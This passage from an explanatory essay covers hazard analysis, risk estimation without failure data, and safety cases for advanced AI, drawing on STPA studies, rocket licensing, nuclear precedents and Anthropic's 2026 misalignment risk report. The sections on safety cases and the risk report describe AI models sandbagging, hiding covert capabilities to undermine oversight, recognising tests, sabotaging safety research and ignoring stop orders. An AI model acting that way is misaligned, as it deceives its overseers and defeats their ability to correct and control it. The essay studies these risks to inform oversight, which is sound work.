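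The same gap appears when the analyst tries to put numbers in the requirements. Leveson and Thomas write that the automatic brakes must come on within "TBD seconds" of touchdown, and an aircraft engineer can calculate that number from the landing speed and runway length. The board needs a similar time limit for withdrawing a dangerous model. That limit depends on how fast the model can do harm, and nobody can calculate that from a diagram of committees.

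The analysis also shows that approval works differently for the two imaginary systems. With System A, the board approves a fixed file of weights. System B keeps learning, so the model the board approves in March is different from the one customers are using by April. The analyst therefore has to ask how long approval of System B can safely last.

### What analysts have found in AI systems

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) make the most direct comparison with older methods in *Beyond the ML Model*. They applied both STPA and FMEA, the failure-table method, to the development of text-to-image models. They interviewed eight people who build or evaluate such models and held workshops with 15 artists. The lead author then spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis.

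For the stage in which engineers prepare the training data, each method produced 22 items. Both showed that a filter meant to remove foreign words might also remove new English words, which often come from marginalised groups. Only STPA identified that the team responsible for the filtering rules might send the rules to the product team too late.

FMEA did better here than the argument about parts might suggest, because preparing data is a series of steps with clear jobs, and an analyst can ask how each step might go wrong. In their FMEA, Rismani and colleagues treated the image model as a single part whose job was to make 16 images per request. The method therefore seems to work quite well for the steps around a model but to make little progress on the model's inner workings. The comparison is rough because the same person led both analyses and nobody on the team had ten years' experience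 in safety engineering.

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) tried STPA on three different systems: a statistical model that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a learning system that sets insulin doses, and text-to-image tools. The four stages carried over, but the analysts had to adapt some of them. It was not always clear who controlled whom. The sepsis alarm is only advice when doctors can ignore it, but it in effect controls them if the hospital requires them to act on it. An AI system that summarizes test results would likewise in effect control a release board that always followed its summary.

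They also had trouble deciding where to draw the boundary of a general-purpose tool. "Use of the demo" was too vague to analyse, so they narrowed it to making and publishing one storyboard. They found a kind of cause that analysts of conventional machines don't usually consider, in which retraining, updates or new uses change what a system can do but the safeguards aren't updated to match.

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, went furthest in turning an analysis into rules that a computer can enforce. Their example is an AI agent, a system that acts through software tools, that resolves calendar conflicts. In one case, it moves a work meeting to make room for the user's clinic appointment and tells colleagues what the appointment is for. The loss is the user's privacy, and the rule is that an email must leave out anything that should be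 kept private from its recipient. A separate program would check each action before the agent could carry it out.

Doshi and colleagues wrote a mathematical model of this arrangement and had software search every sequence of actions up to a set length. The search found leaks only when the rules were absent. They chose a narrow agent because they think precise safety requirements are hard to state for a general-purpose one. Their concern is close to Steven Byrnes's complaint about writing a specification for AGI, and they have shown that the approach can work on something smaller.

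*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) starts from an existing sketch of a safety case for an AI agent working inside a frontier AI company. Mylius drew the control structure, listed unsafe commands and traced four of them to causes ranging from software bugs to commercial pressure and staff with too little authority. Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that an unstructured discussion may miss, but does not claim that only STPA could find them. The sketch was never meant to cover everything, so gaps were to be expected.

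Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, used public documents to describe a typical frontier developer, then applied STPA and two related methods. Using STPA, they found that slow procedures or slow feedback can make a correct order to stop a system come too late to help. One of the other methods is for finding problems that build up even when nothing has failed. They used it to describe how a company might gradually loosen several safeguards at once because staff are busy, tired of false alarms and increasingly trusting. An upgrade can cause a more sudden problem if the safeguards still suit the old model.

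None of this shows that these things are happening. Carlucci and colleagues had no access to any company's operations, and they call their results candidates for someone inside a company to check. They also dropped two ideas, one because it was unrealistic and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality control.

### What developers disclose

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks that set out how they will manage the risks of their models. Mylius found that some frameworks mention using workshops with experts, internal discussions and forecasts to identify hazards, but that none describes a systematic method. The developers may have one and not have published it. Mylius recommends that they name the method they use, so that outsiders can judge how thoroughly they looked for hazards.

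Carlucci and colleagues reviewed the frameworks, risk reports and laws, and noted every job for which the documents name no one. The public record is fairly detailed about technical controls, such as who can access the model's weights, but has much less detail about who is in charge. The documents name nobody responsible for keeping the access rules up to date, assessing catastrophic risk, pausing or restricting a model, or reporting incidents. One named official can approve wider use of a model inside the company before a full audit, but the documents name no one who can restrict that use again.

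For the release board, this would mean that someone is publicly assigned to approve a release but no one is publicly assigned to withdraw it. Someone inside the company may well have that power, but an outsider can't check. This is a useful finding, and it required only public documents and no knowledge of how the models work.

### Whether the list can be complete

Leveson and Thomas correctly call the four types of unsafe command "provably complete". A controller either gives a command or doesn't, and a command it gives can only be wrong in itself, in its timing or in how long it lasts. The claim is easy to misread, though, because it covers only the types of error and not the unlimited number of situations in which an error could happen.

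The diagram may also leave someone out. If customers can retrain the company's model on their own data but the analyst forgets to draw them, none of the four questions will be about those customers. The engineer who didn't know that the two cooling pumps shared a power supply had the same problem, and starting from losses doesn't solve it. Carlucci and colleagues accept that different analysts would probably draw different diagrams and find different hazards.

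Defenders of STPA reasonably reply that no other method can prove completeness either, and that STPA at least makes the analysis traceable. Every unsafe command links back to a hazard and a loss, so a reviewer can see what the analysts considered and add what they missed. Leveson and Thomas also say that in comparisons with older methods, STPA found every cause the others did and many more. But they are describing their own method, and even if it finds more causes than the others, it could still miss some.

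Hazards that nobody has imagined are a harder problem. STPA can help a little, because an analyst can require a response to a hazard without knowing its cause. For example, the analyst can require that the board be able to withdraw a model within a day if the safeguards can't handle it, whether the reason is a clever user or something no one has thought of. The spare fuel channels at Hanford worked like this. But someone still has to notice that the safeguards are failing, and a day may be too long.

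### The model as a single box

Most of these diagrams show the AI model as a single box with arrows going in and out. Critics can fairly object that this leaves out their main worry, which is what happens inside the model.

In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) propose DeepSTPA, a version of STPA in which the analyst also models what the layers of a neural network do and how developers collect and use the training data. They tried it on an automatic emergency braking system. A network that decides when to brake has a narrow job, so it is easier to say what its stages are for. An analyst who tried to model a large language model this way would be unable to say what most of the layers do.

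The other response is to treat the model as a black box and control what goes in and out, as Doshi and colleagues do with their calendar agent. This would work for System B as well as System A, because nothing in the diagram depends on the architecture. STPA also doesn't assume that whatever receives a command will obey it, so an analyst can ask what happens if the model ignores an order to stop. A system that actively looks for ways around its controls is harder to analyze, because analysts have to think of its options before it does. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides prompts to help analysts find ways that control could be lost, but it doesn't cover whether an AI system's goals match those of its owners.

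### An organisation that does not exist yet

STPA replaces a diagram of the machine with a diagram of the people and programs around it, but for AGI nobody knows who or what those will be either. A company, a government, or several of each might run it.

Leveson and Thomas recommend using the method before the design exists. People can decide now who will have the power to switch off a future architecture, even though they can't decide how it will behave. An analyst can add a release board to the diagram before the board exists, find that it would need reports from customers within a day, and make those reports a condition of setting it up.

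The reply works less well if the diagram has no clear top. Barrett and colleagues restrict their work to simple arrangements, excluding systems with many AI agents, systems that improve themselves and systems with no single controller. Byrnes's millions of AGIs at large would be an excluded case. Barrett and colleagues also call the use of their framework for AGI an open question with no evidence yet. STPA looks most useful for AGI in its first months, while the AGI is still inside an organisation that someone can diagram.

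The release board couldn't tell from even a very good list of hazards which to deal with first. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) compares STPA with FMEA and points out that STPA doesn't produce probabilities. Carlucci and colleagues decline to rank their findings because they have no data on how often any of these things go wrong, and they think made-up numbers would give a false impression of precision.

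## Estimating risk with no record of failures

The release board needs to rank hazards. Insurers and engineers usually do this by counting past failures, but AGI has no record of failures, and nobody wants to build one by letting failures happen. People who faced the same problem with other new machines have run tests, used the failure records of similar machines, calculated limits from physics, or broken an accident into steps and asked experts about each. Each method produces a number that depends on an assumption, which is easy to forget once the number is written down.

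### What a clean test run can prove

Suppose a developer gives a model n independent test tasks and it fails none of them. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the developer can rule out any p that would make a clean run less than 5% likely. The largest p left standing satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

and, since p is small, taking logarithms gives

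p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

A developer whose model passes 300 tests without a failure can claim a failure rate of at most 1 in 100. To claim at most 1 in a million, the developer needs about 3 million tests without a failure, or about 4.7 million if the model fails once.

Running 3 million tests on a chatbot is practical if a program can grade the answers. But a model that fails once in a million requests and handles a billion requests a day will fail 1,000 times a day. Showing that a model with that much traffic fails no more than once a day would take 3 billion tests with no failures.

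Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, looked at a much harder target. Airliner makers commonly have to keep catastrophic failures below one per billion hours of flight. That isn't excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Now take an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t₀ hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another t hours is

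t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and about a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. For an even chance of lasting another billion hours, it would first have to run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failing.

An AI developer can shorten the testing time by running copies in parallel. A hundred thousand copies would complete a billion hours of testing in a little over a year. This helps find faults that can occur at any moment, but if the developer resets each copy after a week, the test will miss any fault that takes months to build up.

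An observer who already has good reason to trust the program needs less testing, but then most of the confidence comes from that earlier trust. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of someone who wants a program to have an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, but will test it for only 1,000. That person has to believe more or less from the start that the program has that chance.

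A good track record is one possible reason for trust. If a company's method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer again starts with no opinion, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a company that has released 20 models without a disaster, this is 21/22, which leaves about a 4.5% chance of disaster with the next one. This estimate uses only the track record and assumes that the next model resembles the other 20.

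Fixing faults also has diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to turn up first. In some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini mention, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so failure-free hours from before the repair count for less. For the same reason, the test record of one version of System A, the larger successor to today's models, would only partly apply to the next, and System B's record would lose some of its value every day because the system keeps learning after release.

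Having a second model check the first may not achieve a very low failure rate, because the two may fail together. Programs written by separate teams for the same job fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone.

All these calculations also assume that the test tasks resemble those in real use, and distribution shift breaks that assumption. Suppose 1 real request in 1,000 is a kind the testers never thought of, and the model fails every one of those. It could pass all 3 million tests and then fail a thousand times more often than the calculated limit. Running another 3 million tests of the same kind would lower the calculated limit without changing the real failure rate.

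### How regulators estimate the risk of a new rocket

A company about to launch its first rocket has no launches to count, but the US Federal Aviation Administration still requires a failure probability, which the company needs to check its launch against the limits in *§ 450.101 Safety criteria* of the Code of Federal Regulations. For each launch, the expected number of casualties among the general public may not exceed 1 in 10,000. No member of the public may face more than a 1 in a million chance of becoming a casualty. The limits are looser for people working at neighbouring launch sites, at 2 in 10,000 for the group and 1 in 100,000 for each person.

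Roughly, the company multiplies the probability of each kind of failure by the casualties it would cause, then adds up the results. If the rocket has flown fewer than twice, the company has to base the failure probability on earlier rockets that other people developed and launched in similar circumstances.

A new rocket's estimated risk depends heavily on which rockets count as similar. The FAA's *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005) uses worldwide launches from 1980 to 2002. Developers with no previous successful launch failed in 8 of 11 attempts (73%), while experienced developers with a new rocket failed in 5 of 18 (28%). Because these samples are small, the guide's method uses the top of a 60% confidence interval instead of the raw rate, which gives about 86% for newcomers and 40% for experienced developers. The agency can then adjust the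 figure for the particular company.

After two flights, the estimate is based on the rocket's own record. A rocket that has flown eight times without a failure gets a 9% chance of failing on its ninth flight, and one with two failures in eight gets 28%. The FAA also accepts a simpler method, in which the company adds two imaginary flights to the record, one of them a failure. Eight clean flights then give 1/10, or 10%. The same formula gave 1/22 for the company with 20 safe models.

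The regulator can license a rocket with an 86% chance of failing because the company can calculate where the debris would fall and keep people away from there. Such a rocket meets the public limit if it would cause, on average, no more than about 1.2 casualties per 10,000 failures. With a 9% chance of failing, it could cause about 11. Cutting the chance of failure from 86% to 9% therefore allows only about ten times as many casualties per failure, and a company may be able to reduce the risk as much by choosing a flight path over empty sea.

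US rules also require protection against rare but very bad failures. A company can meet this requirement with a system that aborts the flight, or by showing that no foreseeable kind of failure would cause more than 1 expected casualty per 1,000 times it happened. The second option involves no estimate of how likely the failure is. (The company can also rely on a long enough record of successful flights.)

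A very rough failure probability is good enough for rockets because engineers can estimate the damage much better, using design details such as the rocket's weight, its fuel and the ways it can break up. An AI developer can similarly estimate the damage from an agent that can only read and edit one calendar, but nobody can do this for an AGI with access to the internet and a bank account.

Choosing the comparison group is also much harder for AGI. The FAA's draft guidance, *Probability of Failure Analysis*, tells companies to compare vehicles, approaches to reliability and organisations, including their safety culture and staff turnover. A company can weight each earlier flight from 0 to 1 by similarity, and should check that its categories make a statistical difference. According to the draft, a system's real reliability is typically far below its designers' target until the system is very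 mature.

For System A, the natural comparison group is earlier models from the same company, given less weight because System A is larger. System B has no natural comparison group. An analyst who compares it with new software products will get a tiny probability of catastrophe, while one who compares it with the arrival of a more capable species will get a large one. The FAA could use 29 launches to check whether the developer's experience mattered, but nobody has comparable data for choosing between software products and species.

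### Igniting the atmosphere

Physics can sometimes put a limit on a risk without any record of failures. Some Manhattan Project scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, and that the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere. Three of them set out the calculations in a Los Alamos report in 1946, a year after the first test. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, they concluded that no self-sustaining reaction was likely "whatever the temperature" of the heated air.

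Their argument is an energy budget like Lawson's for fusion machines, but they hoped to find that the losses exceeded the gains. Hot air gains energy when nitrogen nuclei fuse and loses it as radiation, and the reaction can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. Where the scientists didn't know a quantity, such as how readily two nitrogen nuclei react, they assumed a high value, which favored ignition. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature, although the margin became uncomfortably small at the highest ones.

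The bomb appears in this calculation only as a source of heat, so the result covered hydrogen bombs that nobody had designed yet. A safety engineer would like a similar result for AGI. The calculation was possible because the thing in danger was air, which physicists understood much better than future bombs. An AGI could do harm through markets, laboratories, computer networks and people's trust in one another, and nobody has a calculation for these comparable to the energy budget for air.

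The three scientists saw a remote possibility that the air could burn in some more complicated way. They wanted further work because their argument was complex and there was little experimental evidence. Physicists returned to the question in 1979 and ruled out a spreading reaction in either the air or the oceans.

Los Alamos was less successful with another calculation. On 1 March 1954, in the Castle Bravo test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, it detonated a hydrogen bomb with a new solid fuel. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, the designers' best guess was 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the prediction as 6 to 7, and Brookings' *Castle Bravo* as 5 to 6. The bomb produced 15 megatons. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

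Only about 40% of the lithium in the fuel was lithium-6, which the designers were counting on. Their model left out the reactions of lithium-7, which made up the rest and turned out to supply most of the extra energy. As with xenon at Hanford, competent people with a good theory had missed one nuclear process.

The bomb designers had to predict a yield, so they needed every important reaction and a reasonably accurate value for each. The atmosphere calculation was safer in one respect, because the 1946 scientists needed only an upper limit and could overestimate wherever they were unsure. But overestimating the listed reactions does not account for a missing one, and a missing reaction is why the 1954 prediction was wrong.

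### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turn this worry into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A).

A safety report supplies only P(X given A), the risk if its own argument is right. Suppose that figure is 1 in a billion. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw in the argument, and that the risk is 1 in 1,000 if there is one. Then

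P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001,

or about 1 in a million. This is a thousand times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is a fairly low estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They divide possible flaws into errors of theory, errors in the model that applies the theory, and errors of calculation. The error at Castle Bravo was in the model. For errors of calculation, they cite hospitals, where staff get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong even though lives depend on them.

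Their most instructive case is a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York State. Before it started, physicists estimated that the chance it would produce a kind of matter that could destroy the Earth was below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, which is over a million times the estimated risk. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw that experts had missed. The argument relied partly on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but if the Earth had not survived, nobody would be around to notice. They corrected for this and still got a risk below 1 in a trillion per year.

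The weak spot in the formula is P(X given not-A). Nobody knows how to estimate it, as Ord and colleagues admit, and the answer depends on it heavily. If the risk given a flaw were 1 in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the total in their example would be only 2 in a billion. They argue that dropping a pencil, which has no plausible way of ending the world, is about as likely to cause disaster as not dropping it, so the two risks cancel out. That argument doesn't apply to AGI, because people can describe several ways in which it might cause a catastrophe.

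Another objection is that doubt about an argument should be able to lower the risk estimate as well as raise it. It can, but an estimate of 1 in a billion can fall by at most 1 in a billion, and it can rise by far more. The correction therefore matters mainly for tiny estimates. If someone puts the risk from AGI at 10%, a small chance of an error in the reasoning leaves it at about 10%.

Suppose a developer argues that a new model has a 1 in a million chance of causing a catastrophe. Reviewers might think there is a 1 in 20 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 50 chance of catastrophe if it is. These figures are invented but don't seem extreme for a machine whose workings nobody fully understands. The risk is then about 1 in 1,000, and the developer can't reduce it much by improving the calculation that led to 1 in a million.

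A safety case is more reliable if it rests on two independent arguments rather than one. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. Physicists made two arguments for the safety of the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. They argued that any tiny black holes it made would evaporate, and that if such black holes were stable and dangerous, natural ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. An AI developer could likewise combine test results with strict limits on what the model can access. But arguments that share an assumption aren't independent. For example, tests and monitoring might both depend on the model not hiding what it can do.

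### Breaking a disaster into steps

The remaining method is to describe how a disaster could happen, divide that sequence into steps and ask experts to estimate the probability of each. Nuclear engineers have long done this, using tools such as fault trees, and call it probabilistic risk assessment.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) applies the method to AI systems. Assessors first sample the whole range of possible hazards by working through different aspects of the system, so that they don't just list the dangers they already had in mind. They then trace how harm could occur, both forwards from the system and backwards from the damage, and estimate how likely and how severe each route is. They follow a workbook and record their reasoning and uncertainty in it, so that a reviewer who disagrees with an estimate can at least see how they reached it.

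The research organisation SaferAI has concentrated on misuse, particularly cyberattacks. It sets out its general method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) and applies it to nine kinds of attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). The results include the overall increase in expected harm due to AI and how much of it comes from attacks succeeding more often, from a larger number of attacks, and from a change in the targets that attackers can go after.

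An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose criminals attack hospitals 1,000 times a year, 2% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected loss is $20 million a year. Now suppose a new AI model increases the number of attacks to 1,500, the success rate to 4% and the average cost to $1.2 million. The expected loss becomes

1,500 × 0.04 × $1.2 million = $72 million,

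which is 3.6 times as much. The success rate doubled while the other factors rose by half and by a fifth, so the defenders should probably start with whatever is making the attacks succeed.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) proposes estimating risk by showing experts a model's score on a standard test and asking what it implies for a particular step of an attack. If one step is a bottleneck where attackers without AI rarely succeed, such as moving through a large body of code after breaking in, testers know to measure the model's ability at that step. The paper accepts that early estimates must rely heavily on experts because there are few precedents, and notes that the US nuclear regulator also uses expert judgement.

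Small disagreements between experts grow quickly when analysts multiply estimates together. In the hospital example, an expert who thinks AI raises each of the three factors by 10% will predict about 1.3 times the losses, and one who thinks it doubles each factor will predict eight times the losses. If an attack has eight steps and two experts differ by a factor of two on each, always in the same direction, their totals will differ by a factor of 256. Averaging their answers would hide how far apart they are, which is the most useful information.

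SaferAI recommends its cyber estimates for relative and directional uses, such as setting priorities. This seems right, because two experts who disagree about the size of every factor may still agree on which is largest. The same reasoning partly answers Carlucci and colleagues, who refused to rank their hazards because they had no data. A ranking can be right even if the numbers behind it are quite wrong, provided the analysts have not left out the worst route.

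*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that when a decision can't wait, there is no alternative to using rough, disputed probabilities. Engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 had no large statistical trials either, and doing nothing also has risks. These are good reasons to make an estimate, but the estimate may still be inaccurate.

The FAA draft lets rocket companies use risk estimates built up from parts and steps, provided the results are consistent with how often similar rockets have failed. AI analysts can't check a catastrophe model that way, but if the model also predicts how often smaller accidents happen, they can compare those predictions with the actual numbers, as Ord and colleagues suggest for disasters in general. If a cyber model predicts 60 successful attacks on hospitals in a year when there are 600, analysts shouldn't trust its estimates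 for attacks on the power grid.

### Whether developers should set a numerical limit

To decide whether to approve a model, the release board needs both a good risk estimate and a limit on acceptable risk, called a risk criterion. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) found that AI companies did not seem to use such limits. Companies that had decided what would be too dangerous to release had defined it by what a model could do.

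A numerical limit forces a company to state how much danger it is willing to impose on other people, and lets outsiders compare that with the danger society accepts from rockets or reactors. It applies to both System A and System B because it concerns harm rather than architecture. It would also help the board compare the risk of releasing a new version with the risk of delaying it.

The main argument against a limit is that nobody can tell whether a company has met it. Three explosions in ten launches would discredit a rocket company's claim of a 5% failure rate, but a developer that claims a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophe could be wrong by a factor of a thousand and never find out, or find out too late. A company with a product to sell will also tend to choose assumptions that bring the estimate under the limit, even if it isn't being dishonest. Ord and colleagues warn that people who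 build a model with a desired answer in mind are apt to reach it, and they apply the warning to protesters as well as advocates.

Choosing the risk limit is also hard. Suppose a regulator applied the launch limit of 1 expected casualty per 10,000 launches to each release of an AI model. A disaster that would kill a billion people would then need a probability below 1 in 10 trillion. No safety argument is reliable enough to support that, so the limit would amount to a ban. A limit of 1 in 10,000 per release might be achievable, but a hundred releases at that level would carry a combined risk of about 1%, or 10 million expected deaths. A company that sets its own limit is deciding how much risk everyone else should bear, a decision the FAA makes for rockets.

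The case for a numerical limit is strongest for harms that happen often enough to leave a record, such as fraud and ordinary break-ins. A developer could set a limit for these now, publish its forecasts and correct them against reported incidents. For catastrophes, it would be a mistake to approve a release just because the estimated risk is low. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* distinguishes between using a risk limit directly and indirectly to make decisions, and the indirect use seems safer here. The developer's board would start from the risk it was willing to accept, work out which abilities could push a model over that limit if its safeguards were weak, and then test for those abilities. Its estimate would still be rough, but it would have to defend the estimate before a finished model was waiting for approval.

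## Safety cases for systems that are trained, not designed

Engineers use a safety case to show why others should believe a risk estimate. They learned to write safety cases for machines built from a design. AI developers now want to write them for models whose behaviour nobody specified in advance.

### From British reactors to AI companies

Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. Other industries followed, often after a disaster. In 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people, and the public inquiry recommended that offshore operators write safety cases. The regulator sets a goal, the operator explains why its plant meets the goal, and the regulator decides whether to accept the explanation. This approach is attractive for a new technology because the regulator doesn't have to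 write detailed rules for a machine it has never seen.

AI researchers took up safety cases in 2024, when papers by Joshua Clymer et al. and Marie Buhl et al. proposed them for frontier AI. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, began sketching examples, and Google DeepMind and the AI company Anthropic wrote safety cases into their safety frameworks. But in 2025 Anthropic wrote that it had published sketches of arguments but had never prepared a full case, and that it knew of no other frontier developer that had.

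### Claims, arguments and evidence

Lee and colleagues define the three kinds of ingredient in a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is something, such as a test result, that establishes a fact. An argument is the rule that links the evidence to the claim.

Suppose a developer claims that a novice can't use its model to break into a hospital's network. The evidence is that novices attempted 300 practice break-ins with the model's help, and every attempt failed. To connect the evidence to the claim, the developer has to argue that the practice networks were no harder to break into than real hospitals, that the novices were as persistent as real criminals, and that the model performed as well as it can. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, so the case grows into a tree, somewhat like a fault tree with reasons in place of failures.

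People often leave the argument out of a safety case. Feakins and colleagues criticise an AI template in which the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on evidence, with no reasoning in between. A reader can then check that the tests happened but not whether they were the right tests.

The structure of an aircraft's safety case follows the aircraft's design. Lee and colleagues describe how engineers split the claim that the control system is safe into claims about its components, processes and operating conditions, then support these with design checks, test coverage and formal proofs. Once a regulator accepts the case, it mostly stays the same until someone changes the design. A language model's layers don't provide a similar way to divide up the safety claim.

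### Unable, prevented or trustworthy

Clymer and colleagues sorted the arguments open to an AI developer by what stops the harm. The system may be unable to cause it, safeguards may stop the system if it tries, or people may be able to trust it not to try. (They also described a fourth argument, in which people defer to AI advisers whom they have reason to believe, but then someone has to make a case for the advisers.)

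An inability argument requires the least knowledge of how a system works, because if a model can't plan a break-in, it doesn't much matter why. But the developer needs to know that the tests measured the model's full ability. A low score may mean that the testers prompted the model poorly, or that it deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. Sandbagging is hard to rule out without some understanding of the model's internals. The argument no longer applies once the developer trains a stronger model, and it can fail even for the same model if someone connects it to better tools or finds a better way to prompt it. It hardly applies to AGI, because a system that can do nearly any intellectual work can also do most of the harmful kinds.

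In an argument from safeguards, the developer accepts that the system could cause harm, and may even try to, but claims that the safeguards would stop it. This requires a reliable upper estimate of the system's ability to get past the safeguards, but no knowledge of its aims. The argument no longer holds when the system's abilities exceed what the safeguards can stop, when the system is given a new job that they don't cover, or when busy staff loosen them.

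Trustworthiness is the hardest of the three arguments to make. The developer has to show that a system that could do harm won't, even in situations nobody has tested, and this again requires the theory that Steven Byrnes said was missing. Nobody can yet read a model's aims reliably from its weights, so the evidence has to come mainly from the model's behavior and training. In principle, this is the only one of the three arguments that could still hold after a large increase in ability. But the training that makes a model more able may also change its inclinations, so the developer has to make the argument again for each version. System B keeps learning after release, so the argument for it could stop holding without anyone deciding to change the system.

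A good case therefore states when it stops applying. Anthropic's first full attempt, a 2025 pilot, did this. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the case covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and any future models within a specified scope. METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI systems and companies' claims about their risks.

### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

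Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains a much more developed case. One part of it concerns misalignment, meaning that a model acts on aims or in ways its developers did not intend. It addresses the specific risk that a model with wide access inside an organisation could use that access to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, making a later catastrophe more likely. The case applies to Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, as of 15 July 2026. It covers eight routes to harm, including sabotage of safety research, flaws hidden in code for a later model to exploit, and interference with decisions inside a major government.

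*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's guide posted on the forum LessWrong, lays out the structure. Anthropic divides misalignment into three types and estimates the expected harm from each as a product of three factors, which are roughly

chance that it exists × harm it would lead to × chance that safeguards fail.

| Type of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm it would lead to | Chance that safeguards fail |
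|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | High | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, across most situations | Very low (Claim 3) | No estimate | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, only in certain situations | Low (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

Two more claims cover what the table leaves out. Claim 7 is that the eight routes are enough to consider, and Claim 8 is that there is little risk of anyone deliberately engineering misalignment. According to the guide, both are unsatisfying, and the support for Claim 7 amounts to Anthropic having tried hard to think of other routes. Any list of hazards has the same completeness problem, and Anthropic can't really be blamed for not solving it.

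Claim 1, which has no cell in the table, is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. Most of the other claims depend on this one. Much of the remaining evidence comes from searches that found nothing bad, which is reassuring only if a misaligned model would have left something to find.

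Claim 2 concerns misbehaviour that Anthropic has seen. According to the guide, the company finds the examples concerning but not catastrophic, and thinks the models were trying to do their tasks well, with no hidden agenda. It adds that sandbagging is hard to detect, and that it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of a recent incident at AISI.

For Claim 3, that severe misalignment across most situations is very unlikely, there are four lines of evidence:

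- Earlier Anthropic models, trained in similar ways, showed nothing of the kind.
- When researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the results were conspicuous. Anthropic has less confidence in this evidence since a hacking incident that involved OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face.
- The training process probably did not produce a model that behaves well all through training and badly afterwards.
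- Anthropic's own tests for misalignment gave it plenty of chances to show up.

Anthropic says each of these makes the misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that together they make it "very unlikely". Modest pieces of evidence can add up like that if they are independent. To use invented numbers, suppose a model has a 1 in 10 chance of being severely misaligned before testing, and each of four checks would miss the problem 1 time in 5. If the checks fail independently, all four miss it 1 time in 625, and a clean result on all of them lowers the chance of misalignment to about 1 in 5,600. Now suppose there is also a 1 in 20 chance that a misaligned model can hide from all four checks at once. The same clean results then lower the chance only to about 1 in 180, which is over thirty times higher. Anthropic's pieces of evidence all depend on Claim 1, just as both cooling pumps depended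 on the same power supply.

Anthropic concedes this in its list of limitations. The models may have stronger covert capabilities or recognise tests more often than it believes, and either would weaken Claims 1 and 3. Abilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale, which is also the worry about System A. Misalignment confined to certain situations may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

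In April Anthropic rated the overall risk for an earlier Mythos model as very low, though higher than for previous models. In August it raised the rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The change is to the company's credit, since a safety case whose conclusion never changes probably isn't responding to evidence. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was sceptical of such reports at first but now finds them valuable because, as he writes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic disclosed alarming things it could have kept quiet.

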